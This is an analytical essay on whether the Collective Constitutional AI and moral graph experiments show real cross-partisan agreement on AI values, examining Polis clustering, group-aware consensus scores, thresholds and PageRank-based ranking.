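# Whether cross-partisan consensus in AI value elicitation reflects genuine agreement

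## The two experiments and what genuine agreement would require

A small number of employees usually decide how a company's chatbot should behave, including whether and how it answers questions about abortion. In 2023, some developers and research groups tried asking the public instead. *Value elicitation* is any procedure for asking people which values or rules an AI system should follow and turning their answers into something a developer can train a model on.

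People cite two American experiments, published a week apart in October 2023, as evidence that Republicans and Democrats agree on the values AI should follow. If the parties wanted different chatbots, a developer who asked both would have to pick a side or build two products. The experiments seem to suggest that developers can avoid that choice. Whether the agreement is genuine matters to people who hope for one model that everybody can trust. It also matters to those who go further and propose *idealization*, which means replacing people's present values with those they would hold under better conditions, such as more knowledge or longer reflection. Both projects would have a poor starting point if the consensus disappeared on closer examination.

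### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, ran the first experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into AI. They called it Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI) and invited about 1,000 US adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2023). Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. The organizers reworded the statements with broad support as principles and trained a model on them. They concluded that participants largely agreed with one another.

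The list of principles is a *constitution*, a document that developers use to train a model. Each principle is a rule for choosing between two answers, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." During training, the model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle. The chatbot learns from these picks what sort of answer to give. The people who voted on the principles therefore supplied the wording but never judged an actual answer, which was left to the grader. The participants' list is called the Public constitution, and Anthropic's own list, used for comparison, is called the Standard constitution.

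The voting took place on Polis, an online platform whose developers describe it in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021). Organizers start with a brief request and some *seed statements*, so that the first visitors have something to vote on. Each participant sees statements one at a time and presses agree, disagree or pass. Anyone may submit a new statement, subject to moderation, but nobody can reply to anyone else's. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and it sorts people who voted alike into *opinion groups*.

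Opinion groups do not necessarily correspond to political parties. A group could consist almost wholly of Republicans, or of equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats who want the same things from a chatbot, and an observer cannot tell which from the votes alone. Polis also gives each statement a score for *group-aware consensus* (GAC), which is high only when every opinion group tends to agree with the statement. The CCAI organizers used that score to choose their principles.

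### The moral graph

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group with a grant from OpenAI, published the other experiment on 24 October 2023. The institute recruited 500 Americans to match the national population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one came from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one asked what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

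A chatbot interviewed each participant about how ChatGPT should answer and why, and asked for the reasons behind any slogans. It then drafted a *values card*, a short text listing what a person pays attention to when choosing by a value, which the participant could edit. Participants then read machine-written stories about someone moving from one value to another and voted on whether that person had become wiser. Where voters broadly agreed that the person had, the organizers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, and the network of these arrows is the *moral graph*. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives a fuller account and names the procedure Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE). The organizers concluded that people from opposed camps could converge on which values are wiser, even on divisive topics.

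### What each team claimed

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the original announcement of the moral graph finding, says that when a user asks a chatbot for advice about abortion, "Republicans and Democrats come to agreement on values it should use to respond", and that they do so "despite having different views about abortion itself." Klingefjord and colleagues later described the same finding as "value convergence for contentious topics like abortion across the political spectrum".

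This claim about two named parties is made without hedging, but it covers only agreement on what the chatbot should take into account. The Meaning Alignment Institute grants that people "will always disagree about how exactly models should respond". The claim could therefore be true even if a Republican and a Democrat endorsed the same values card but disagreed about every answer the chatbot gave.

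The CCAI claim is much weaker. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) says that low polarization and high consensus among its participants suggest that public participation in AI development "could potentially transcend partisan divides." This is a conjecture about what such exercises might achieve. The paper does not report that Republicans and Democrats agreed, and its sample was balanced by age, gender, income and geography, but not by party. It is much firmer in treating the participants' agreement as a sign of real common ground, but it does not report their politics, so citing CCAI as proof of bipartisan agreement goes beyond what the paper claims.

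### Four conditions for genuine agreement

What would it take for Republicans and Democrats to agree on a value, as opposed to looking as if they did? At least this much:

1. Substantial majorities of both parties hold the view.
2. They mean the same thing by it.
3. They would give the same answer again under an equivalent question.
4. The procedure did not produce the answer.

Approval in condition 1 has to be counted separately for each party, because a pooled figure can mislead. If 95 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans in an evenly split sample approve of a rule, overall approval is 70 percent. That looks like consensus, even though most Republicans do not support the rule. No theory defines how large "substantial" is, but it has to be comfortably more than half in each party.

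The shares of each party that approve need not be equal. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter standard for answers on controversial topics, "maximum equal approval". Under this standard, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. A rule with 85 percent support in one party and 70 percent in the other fails the equality requirement, though it is plainly popular in both. Conversely, an answer that satisfies 40 percent of each side might be the best equal result available, but it would not show agreement.

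The remaining conditions concern what is being counted. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should find out whether people's responses are preferences before working out how to combine them. They focus mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a chatbot's answers and the ratings are used to train it. They want raters to share an understanding of the terms, hold stable attitudes, and answer through an interface that does not distort what they think. Conditions 2, 3 and 4 are almost the same as these three requirements.

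People who genuinely agree on a statement must mean roughly the same thing by it. Their readings need not be identical, as long as they would steer a chatbot in the same direction most of the time. Suppose Ann, a Republican, and Ben, a Democrat, both press agree on "The AI must be fair and impartial." Ann pictures a chatbot that gives each side of a political dispute equal room, while Ben pictures one that follows the evidence even when it embarrasses one side. Both are sincere, and both would answer the same way next month. Asking them again will not expose the difference, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, because each applies a private reading consistently. Detecting it takes interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups respond to the same item. Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar point about "honesty", which their values cards divide into several concerns, including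 the strength of one's evidence and how a listener might misunderstand.

Condition 3 guards against answers that don't reflect a settled opinion. In a 1964 study that Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart bore little relation to each other. A *non-attitude* is a survey answer from someone who has no settled opinion on the question. Questions about principles for AI seem likely to produce non-attitudes, since many people will never have thought about those principles before the survey. *Acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, causes a similar problem. If a respondent agrees that an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, and a minute later agrees that it should do the reverse, the organizers have learned very little about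 that person's views.

An equivalent question may be the same question asked later, the same question reworded, or a reversed version in which agreeing means the opposite. Good equivalents are harder to write than they sound. Ghafouri and colleagues present "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" as logically equivalent, but they don't seem quite equivalent, because a chatbot that never says anything deceives nobody, yet few people would call it honest.

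Condition 4 is the hardest to apply, because every procedure affects the answers. The chatbot interview in the moral graph experiment is meant to move people past their first response. A good conversation with a friend does this too, and nobody thinks the friend manufactured the resulting opinion. The condition should therefore allow reflection but rule out answers that would have been different if equally reasonable organizers had set things up another way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that if endorsements depend on how people are asked, different procedures will yield different constitutions. Klingefjord and colleagues raise this worry about their own stories, and say more work is needed to learn how far a convincing story can sway a participant.

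Some critics would also require that people have talked to each other. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that the developers of Polis have turned consensus from something people achieve in discussion into a pattern that software finds in votes. One of Connor's informants, Rogier de la Rive Box, leads a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and gave it up. He thinks consensus requires "physical discussion". That may well be right about collective decisions, where it matters whether the losers accept the outcome, but it seems wrong about agreement in values. Two people who have never met can hold the same value, just as they can hold the same factual belief.

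These four conditions may be too strict for some purposes, and many ordinary opinion polls might not meet them all. A company that only wants to know whether a rule will provoke complaints can rely on condition 1 alone. Saying that the two parties share values is a stronger claim, and it requires the other three conditions as well.

### What else could explain the agreement

Critics' first explanation for the consensus is abstraction. Connor warns that a planned use of language models in Polis may produce only an "appearance of agreement" through generic, widely acceptable statements. Both teams partly concede the point. The Meaning Alignment Institute holds that people agree much more when the question is "slightly more abstract", but regards this as a merit of its method because it thinks the abstract question gets closer to what people care about. Huang and colleagues caution that people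 may agree on a high-level principle but disagree on how to implement it.

If abstraction explains the result, agreement should decline and answers should split by party as the questions get more specific. A study could test this by showing Republicans and Democrats the same pairs of chatbot replies and asking which reply better follows the principle they all endorsed. If both parties mostly pick the same replies, they agree on more than the wording, but if their picks split by party, the wording is all they agreed on. If people disagree, but not along party lines, the principle is too vague to guide anyone.

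The agreement may also be a result of *sampling*, meaning that the people who answered agree but the parties do not. Both teams recruited through online survey companies, and the CCAI organizers admitted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI. A Republican who follows AI news and fills in surveys may have more in common with a Democrat who does the same than with other Republicans. Matching the national proportions does not fix this, because a sample can include the right number of Republicans without representing Republicans as a whole. Testing this explanation would require asking the same questions of randomly drawn members of each party, including those with no interest in AI. If the parties differed only in the new sample, that would suggest the original agreement came from how participants were recruited.

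*Agenda-setting by designers* can happen without bad faith. Designers have to choose the topic, write the seed statements, discard unusable submissions and decide how much support is enough. In the moral graph experiment, they also had to instruct a language model to write the stories. To its credit, Anthropic published a long list of the judgment calls it made in CCAI and acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with them. A moderator who removes statements for being off-topic or poorly worded may also remove some that the parties would have disagreed about.

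If the consensus came from the designers' choices, it should change when those choices change. A second team with different politics could test this by running the same procedure on a comparable sample, with its own seed statements and moderators, and comparing the top-ranked results. For the moral graph, the team could also run a sharper test by writing an equally persuasive story in which someone gives up the supposedly wiser value for the other one. If voters judge that this person has grown wiser too, the storytelling is producing the votes.

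These explanations can all be partly true, even if some of the agreement is real, so it makes little sense to ask which one is correct. They can also reinforce each other. When moderators remove contentious statements, the general ones remain, so agenda-setting produces abstraction. People without settled opinions are probably quicker to accept a general statement than a specific one, and probably more easily swayed by a persuasive story. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of each party endorses a principle. A broader sample might lower that to 80 percent, and asking about concrete cases might lower it to 65. Agreement among 65 percent of both parties would still be worth having, though it would be considerably less than the original 90 percent.

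## Checking what the Collective Constitutional AI experiment measured

All of Huang and colleagues' findings about agreement come from one table of votes. Their 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements, 275 of which remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which matches the number of votes per submitted statement.) Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups. The organizers then scored each statement by how widely both groups agreed with it, kept those that scored at least 0.723, and merged and reworded them into the 75 principles of the Public constitution.

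None of these steps uses party affiliation, and the organizers did not balance their sample by it. They relied on demographic records from a survey company, PureSpectrum, which did not let them include race. They also decided not to break the votes down by any demographic variable, partly for privacy and partly because they did not want to claim to speak for particular groups or highlight differences between them. Those are decent reasons, but anyone who cites CCAI as evidence about Republicans and Democrats has to infer that the two parties agreed from the fact that two opinion groups did.

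Politics comes up once, in a test of the finished models on OpinionQA, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans of different ideologies. The model trained on the Public constitution was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to respondents in every group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the model trained on the Standard constitution. The organizers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. In their original announcement, Huang and colleagues add that both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. These results don't show which participants voted for what.

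### How the software formed two groups

The partisan reading depends on how Polis forms the opinion groups. Most cells in the table of votes are empty, because 38 votes per person cover only about 14 percent of 275 statements. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes how Polis groups participants despite these gaps. Polis first fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It then runs a principal components analysis, which finds the two directions along which participants differ most and gives everyone a position on a flat map. Finally, it uses k-means clustering, which places a number of center points on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each center to the middle of its people, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group.

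Polis chooses the number of centers by trying several and keeping the one with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people sit to their own group than to the next. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups and that k-means can find only a narrow range of patterns. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* adds that principal components analysis is not meant for binary data such as agree and disagree votes, and that k-means can put people in a group whose center is far from their own views.

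In *It Takes Three to Converse*, a study of 119 Polis conversations, Gelauff (2026) found that the software can report only two to five groups. Polis would therefore divide even a public that agreed about nearly everything into two groups. CCAI's two groups are the minimum, so their number is not evidence that participants were either divided or united. Polis also starts each new round of clustering from the previous one, which Gelauff gives as one reason nobody can reproduce the exported groups from the votes alone.

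The published picture of CCAI's groups shows 708 people in one and 386 in the other, a total of 1,094 that includes invalid participants the organizers later removed. The number of Republicans in each group is unknown. A separate Polis exercise on AI, for which the organizers did know people's party, suggests that the groups may match party only loosely. *Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, describes groups of 773 and 273 people drawn from over 1,000 Americans. The smaller group was more Republican, but only by 12.7 percent. If CCAI's groups were similar, each contained plenty of people from both parties.

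### How a party gap can pass the consensus test

Group-aware consensus is a product. For two groups, A and B, the score of a statement *s* is

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

where each factor is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. To estimate it, one divides the group's agree votes by all its votes on the statement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses a slightly different name for the same score, recommends adding 1 to the first number and 2 to the second, so that a statement without any votes starts at one half.

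A GAC score is the product of the two groups' agreement rates, so if both groups agree at the same rate, that rate is the square root of the score. CCAI's 275 statements had an average GAC of 0.64, which corresponds to 80 percent agreement in each group, and a median of 0.70 (84 percent). The lowest score was 0.04 (20 percent) and the highest was 0.96 (98 percent). The cut-off was 0.723 (85 percent).

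Suppose that each of the two opinion groups is half Democratic and half Republican, and that in each group 100 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans agree with a statement. Agreement in each group averages 86 percent, so the GAC is 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. The statement passes despite a 28-point gap between the parties, with the same score as a statement that 86 percent of each party supports.

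One might think that the problem is the mixed groups, and that the score would expose the gap if the opinion groups happened to coincide with the parties. It would, but only just:

| Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree | GAC if each group is half and half | GAC if the groups are the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 72% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.50 |

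In the second row, the statement would narrowly miss the cut-off if the groups were the parties. The product of two rates equals the square of their average minus the square of half the gap between them, so a 28-point gap lowers the product by only 0.14 squared, or about 0.02. With two groups, GAC mostly measures how popular a statement is overall, and only a very large gap changes it much.

This arithmetic also gives the partisan reading some support. If half the sample is Republican, a statement can't get 85 percent agreement while most Republicans reject it. If the groups were politically mixed, at least 70 percent of Republicans must have agreed with any statement that passed. The figure falls to about 64 percent in the worst case for groups of 708 and 386, where all the dissenters are Republicans in the larger group. Both figures assume that the people who voted on each statement resembled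 the whole sample. So in an evenly divided sample, every CCAI principle would have met the first condition for genuine agreement, substantial majorities in both parties, even though nobody counted votes by party.

But the experiment did not aim to recruit an evenly divided sample, and many Americans belong to neither party. If Republicans made up a quarter of each opinion group and everyone else agreed, a statement could pass with support from only 41 percent of Republicans. Without knowing how many Republicans took part, we can't tell whether the cut-off guarantees support from most of them.

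### The polarization index

Huang and colleagues back up the GAC scores with a second measure, a "polarization index" that ignores opinion groups altogether. For each statement they take the share of votes that agree, subtract the share that disagree, drop the sign, and subtract the result from 1:

PI = 1 − |agree share − disagree share|

The index is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. Its median across CCAI's statements was 0.25, or 0.23 in a second version that shrinks the index in proportion to the number of passes.

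A vote of 87.5 percent to 12.5 percent gives an index of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, whichever party the dissenters belong to. In a sample split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, the dissenters could be one in eight of each party, or a quarter of Republicans and no Democrats. If Republicans are only a quarter of the sample, the dissenters could be half of all Republicans.

The index's name is also a little misleading. People who worry about polarization usually mean two camps that disagree on issue after issue, and an index that treats each statement separately cannot reveal camps. If all 275 statements split 87.5 to 12.5, the same eighth of the participants might have lost every vote, and the chatbot's rules would then be a list of things that one group dislikes. Or a different eighth might have lost each time, so that everyone got most of what they wanted. The polarization scores would be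 identical in both cases. Voting researchers have separate measures for such differences. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) calculates several for other Polis conversations.

In one respect, though, the index is a better guide to agreement than GAC, because it is low both when nearly everyone accepts a statement and when nearly everyone rejects it. One participant's proposal that "AI should be an ordained minister" failed for lack of support, so its GAC must have been low. But if most people voted against it, they also agreed on something about how an AI should behave.

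### Where the cut-off came from

The 0.723 cutoff came from a decision about length, not a judgment about how much agreement is enough. The organizers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's Standard constitution and wanted the Public constitution to contain the same number. They split the public's statements into separate ideas and went down the list from the highest GAC until they had 95, and the last statement they took scored 0.723.

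Huang and colleagues did this because they did not intend to change the training method and thought it more likely to work on a document of familiar length and density. Matching the two constitutions also made the resulting models easier to compare. They acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point and name other options. They could have picked a different threshold, or matched the number of principles in the Standard constitution (58) instead of the number of ideas. They could also have avoided a cut-off by keeping every statement and having the training process draw on the popular ones more often.

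Since the median score was 0.70, at least half of the statements fell below the cutoff, including some that about 84 percent of each group supported. Most pollsters would call that a consensus. If Anthropic's own document had been twice as long, many of the excluded statements would be in the Public constitution.

Any approval threshold ignores how strongly people object. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to study which options a society should consent to, given what its members find acceptable. They prove that a threshold is the only rule that judges each option separately and meets a few basic fairness requirements. They also show that a threshold can leave small minorities without a veto. If an option needs 85 percent approval, a minority of up to 15 percent cannot block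 it, however strongly its members object. The approval share is the same whether the objectors are scattered people who mildly dislike the option or a cohesive group that considers it the worst on the list.

Their first remedy gives each group blocking power in proportion to its size. A fifth of the voters can exclude an option if all of them disapprove of it and all of them rank more than four fifths of the options above it. This rule protects minorities, but it can let through options that almost nobody approves of. The version they prefer, the *approval-weighted veto core*, compares the number of objectors with the number of approvers instead of with the whole electorate. Twenty objectors against eighty approvers can then block anything in their shared bottom quarter, and a majority can block anything it disapproves of. They tried these rules on 319 cases in which people had ranked four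 AI answers to an ethical prompt. In 50 of them, a simple majority threshold accepted an answer that a minority could have blocked with less than its proportional share of power, which the approval-weighted rule never did.

CCAI would probably do better on the same test because its threshold was far stricter than a simple majority. GAC is also supposed to protect minorities. The Computational Democracy Project points out that one small group united against a statement can keep its score down even if everybody else is in favor. This protection depends on the minority having an opinion group of its own. Suppose that only 20 percent of a minority making up a tenth of the participants agree with a rule, while everyone else supports it. If the minority forms a separate group, the GAC is at most 0.20 and the rule fails. If the clustering spreads the minority evenly over two larger groups, agreement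 in each is 92 percent, the GAC is 0.85, and the rule passes easily. Because CCAI had only two groups, any minority much smaller than a third of the sample probably had no group of its own.

The veto rules would be hard to apply to CCAI after the fact, because they require people's rankings of the options. Participants had no way to record that one proposed rule mattered to them far more than another.

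### The constitution and the full distribution of scores

The 75 principles in the Public constitution are all popular because the organizers picked popular statements. Their popularity therefore doesn't show that Americans agree about AI, although people sometimes cite the constitution as evidence that they do.

The same procedure would produce a consensus document on almost any subject. Suppose 1,000 people voted on 275 statements about abortion law, and the organizers kept the top ideas until they had 95. The list would include "Doctors should tell patients the truth" and "Nobody should threaten clinic staff," but not "Abortion should be legal until the twentieth week." Republicans and Democrats could both sign the finished document, but their signatures wouldn't show that they agreed about abortion. In CCAI, the statements that failed for lack of consensus between the groups included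 two opposing ones on the common good and individual liberty, which were about as close as the list came to an old dispute between left and right.

The distribution of scores over all 275 statements is evidence of how divided the participants were, because it includes the statements that missed the cut-off. The median was 0.70, whereas a more divided group could have produced a median of 0.3. The position of the cut-off is also evidence, because with a more divided group the organizers would have had to go much further down the list, to a lower threshold, to collect 95 ideas.

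The strongest evidence Huang and colleagues offer is the voting on all the statements, not just those used in the constitution. They report that typical GAC scores were high and typical polarization scores low. They had deliberately included contentious seed statements to capture a range of perspectives, and participants could add whatever they felt was missing. Participants were also diverse in age, income and region, so the agreement is unlikely to come from a single social group. The organizers conclude that there is common ground on which to base a chatbot's rules and that few subgroups would feel ignored enough to reject the result, but they want to avoid strong claims about the will of the US public as a whole.

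The first half of that conclusion is well supported, since most participants agreed with most of the statements they saw. The second half is harder to infer, because a subgroup can feel ignored without lowering a median.

The full distribution describes agreement about a pool of statements that moderators had already shaped, and it counts repeated ideas more than once. Among the winning statements, the organizers found ten about objectivity and bias, including "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased." They merged these for the constitution, but the GAC and polarization figures cover the 275 statements before merging. If people are more likely to resubmit popular ideas than unpopular ones, which seems plausible, the median overstates agreement compared with counting each idea once.

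### What a reanalysis could show

Anyone can check some of this, because the organizers published the votes, before and after cleaning, along with their code and an anonymized file of participant demographics. According to the Computational Democracy Project, a standard Polis export lists each vote with a voter ID, a statement ID and a timestamp.

With these data, a researcher could count each idea once and recalculate the median. They could also form the opinion groups again with other methods, or with three, four or five groups instead of two. Gelauff urges everyone who runs a Polis conversation to do their own analysis once voting closes. It is more useful to compare rankings than scores across different numbers of groups, since 85 percent agreement in every group gives a GAC of 0.72 with two groups but 0.44 with five. If the same statements ranked highest under every reasonable grouping,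 the choice of algorithm would no longer be a concern.

Finding out whether the same people kept losing would be harder. Two participants who each voted on 38 of 275 statements would have only about five in common if Polis had picked the statements at random. That is very little evidence for judging whether they belong to the same bloc, though patterns among hundreds of people might still emerge.

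Reanalyzing the published votes cannot reveal the gap between Republicans and Democrats, because party is not among the variables the organizers say they collected. A researcher could use votes on one rejected statement as a rough proxy. It said developers should not train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, and people who agreed with it were presumably more likely to be Republican than those who did not. If they supported the winning principles at nearly the same rate as everyone else, that would be mildly encouraging, but the test would be weak because many Republicans must have voted the other way or never seen the statement.

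Nobody seems to have published a reanalysis of CCAI by party, or even by this kind of stand-in for party. Others have reused the data for different purposes. *C3AI* (2025), a framework for writing and testing constitutions, based new principles on the 20 statements with the most agreement and those with the most disagreement, but did not examine which participants had agreed.

Work on other public discussions shows that researchers can use old votes to study new questions. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested whether vague statements win broader support, as the abstraction explanation would predict. They had a language model play a range of stakeholders and judge what each statement would permit or prohibit in concrete cases, and they counted a statement as ambiguous if these judgments conflicted. They compared the ambiguity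 scores with real votes in two large discussions, one of them a Polis conversation about Uber. The more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents.

That counts against the idea that vague wording creates apparent consensus, although simulated stakeholders may miss ambiguities that real ones would notice, and people may have firmer opinions about taxis than about chatbots. Running the same test on CCAI's 275 statements would require no new participants. But to learn how each party's supporters vote, someone would have to put the statements to a new sample and ask people which party they support.

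## Checking what the moral graph experiment measured

Unlike CCAI, the moral graph experiment recorded the politics of its participants, whom the Meaning Alignment Institute recruited through Prolific, an online panel. The institute could therefore have reported how many Republicans and Democrats voted for each arrow in its graph, but it broke down by party only a survey about the experience of taking part. To confirm that the parties had converged, it searched its data for individual Republicans and Democrats who ended up approving of the same value.

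### What counts as a value

Klingefjord and colleagues object that when two people upvote "The AI should be fun" on Polis, nobody can tell which values they hold or whether they share them. They wanted people to vote on something more specific, so they started from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because being open is just a means to getting dinner.

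They then define values by what people pay attention to. An *attentional policy* is anything a person attends to when making a choice, and it is *constitutive* if the person considers attending to it part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. Under the "Igniting Curiosity" card, for example, a chatbot should look for moments when the user's eyes light up and for chances to guide the user toward a passion.

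By this definition, slogans are not values. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another, such as "Abortion is Murder" or "Defund the Police". The interviewer tries to find the values behind such statements. Participants' criteria behind "pro-choice" included whether one can encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. The question behind a rule about obeying a religious leader was whether one can help her find people with more life experience. A Republican and a Democrat could easily accept both.

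Some of the agreement therefore follows from the definition of a value. Klingefjord and colleagues list several ways their process avoids conflict, and the main one is that many conflicts are "illusory" because one of the supposed values is really a slogan. On this account, two people who disagree about whether abortion is murder don't disagree about values. This is a reasonable thing to study, and the researchers are open about it, but it makes the finding a claim about what Republicans and Democrats share once their political commitments have been set aside.

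The definition also doesn't settle what should be set aside. Many opponents of abortion pay attention to the life of the unborn child for its own sake. That is clearly a value by Taylor's test, but whether it appears on a card depends on how the interview goes.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, published two months before the results, advises against using the process to decide which group wins and which loses, and openly describes how each stage filters out such questions. The interview is meant to drop collective goals. On the next screen, participants judge which values are wise, as opposed to which serve their group, and the last screen is based on the assumption that people can find a balance between competing values. Even someone who starts with "white supremacy" is supposed to end with a relatable motive, such as protecting their community. The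 institute considers the filtering acceptable if most problems have win-win solutions. Most problems may have them, but an experiment designed on that assumption can't be strong evidence for it.

### From the interview to the arrows

When a participant answered with a slogan, the GPT-4 chatbot conducting the interview had a few standard follow-up questions. It could ask what they attend to in similar choices, what good thing a rule is meant to protect, when they had lived by the value themselves, or whom they admire for living by it. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 percent of participants arrived at a card and that the whole process took a median of 15 minutes.

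Software compared each new card with the existing ones. If a language model judged that two cards would direct a person's attention to exactly the same things, the software offered the participant the existing card. When asked afterward, 95 percent said the merged card represented them well. Merging left 85 distinct values, or roughly six people per value if everyone submitted one.

With the cards merged, a simple test of party agreement is to count how many of the 85 values both Republicans and Democrats arrived at. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report that number. In its announcement, the institute says only that the parties "do actually surface slightly different values when they talk to the chatbot."

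Participants next looked through a mixed list and picked other people's values that they thought wise for their question. Each person then judged three stories written by GPT-4, and these votes make up the graph. The software chose stories close to the participant's own value. In one story, someone who believes in discipline gets absorbed in astronomy and concludes that curiosity motivates people better.

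In the technical sense used here, a person considers one value "wiser" than another in a given context if, having learned to choose by the first, they no longer need the second. The new value may clarify what mattered about the old one, which Taylor calls an epistemic gain. Or it may balance the old one against other concerns, making it what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a more comprehensive value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone torn between honesty and tact who comes to see both as part of respect for the other person, and so learns when each should come first.

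The rule for drawing an arrow differs between the two accounts of the experiment. In the original announcement, participants could call the change an increase in wisdom, a decrease, or a move to an unrelated or parallel concern, or they could say they were unsure. The institute threw out an arrow if a "substantial minority" thought it should point the other way. It also threw out arrows with high *entropy*, a measure of how widely answers are spread:

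H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of voters who gave answer i. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 2 when voters divide evenly among all four. The announcement refers readers to the code for the details. In the 2024 paper, participants could answer yes, no or not sure, and an arrow needed only a majority.

As with CCAI's cut-off, the level of support for an arrow limits how far apart the parties could be. If voters were evenly split between the two parties, 90 percent support would require at least 80 percent of each party, but 60 percent support could include as few as 20 percent of Republicans. Neither the announcement nor the paper lists the levels of support.

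### How PageRank picks the winning values

Every arrow belongs to a context, a phrase such as "When advising someone in distress", and each context has its own winning values. To find them, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the algorithm Google developed for ranking web pages by the links between them. In its usual form, a value v gets the score

PR(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(u)/L(u)

The sum runs over every value u that has an arrow to v. L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, N is the number of values, and d is a constant, typically 0.85. A value scores well if high-scoring values point to it.

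Suppose that three values each have one arrow to M, and M has a single arrow to D. D ranks first, with a score about 13 percent higher than M's despite having fewer arrows, because the people who thought M wiser than their own value have in effect voted for D as well. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everybody for a referral and following the chain. The ranking method assumes that wisdom is transitive, so that anyone who prefers M to their own value, and hears that D improves on M, would prefer D too. The researchers think this holds for at least one step and want more research on longer chains.

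Because of this assumption, a winning value might have little direct support from one party. If most Republicans accept the three arrows to M but reject the arrow from M to D, D still wins as long as enough Democrats accept that last arrow to give it a majority. Klingefjord and colleagues reject looking for values that the most diverse people agree on, because they think it would select "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge."

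A value called "Informed Autonomy" shows how much the ranking method can matter. To test whether the process promotes expertise, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model find the 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among them, appearing in 22 percent (about 13). As more votes came in, it rose to the top when ranked by PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes.

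Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a success, since people with experience of the problem had influence they would not have had in a simple vote. "Informed Autonomy" is also the value for which a breakdown of votes by party would be most informative. Their table contrasting left and right on abortion places criteria about affirming the girl's autonomy on the left. If most Republicans also accepted the arrows leading to "Informed Autonomy", that would be impressive evidence of convergence. If they didn't, the process put a value associated with one side at the top of the most divisive question. The published figures are compatible with both outcomes.

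### How little conflict the graph contains

The finished graph has 85 values and 100 arrows. According to the original announcement, 71 potential arrows had enough votes to consider, and the institute dropped only 2 because voters disagreed about the direction. Klingefjord and colleagues say they left out unresolvable conflicts about 4 percent of the time. They also found one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting value, and they ignored its arrows when ranking. (Nobody explains how 71 candidates became 100 arrows. A majority rule lets more through than the original one, which might account for it.)

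These numbers are better evidence of agreement than the graph itself, which includes only the arrows that voters accepted, just as the Public constitution includes only popular statements. But the figure of 2 out of 71 covers only arrows that a good number of voters think should be reversed. Voters who regard the two values as separate concerns also deny that one is wiser, but their disagreement doesn't make an arrow's direction contested.

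Participants also voted only on possible arrows between values that a language model had first grouped as plausibly wiser versions of each other. With 85 values there are 3,570 possible pairs, so 100 arrows cover fewer than 3 percent of them. Many of the other pairs would make no sense as comparisons, but some might be the ones on which the parties clash.

Klingefjord and colleagues' examples show how values can coexist in the graph without anyone reconciling them. In the parenting scenario, participants found curiosity wiser than discipline but did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, so the graph has no arrow between those two. In the abortion scenario, one branch concerns religion and has its own winning value, "Faith-anchored personal growth". A devout Republican and a secular Democrat could each be content with a different branch. A chatbot could use both branches,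 depending on whom it was talking to, and that may be the right outcome for a product, but it would not mean that the two people agreed on a value.

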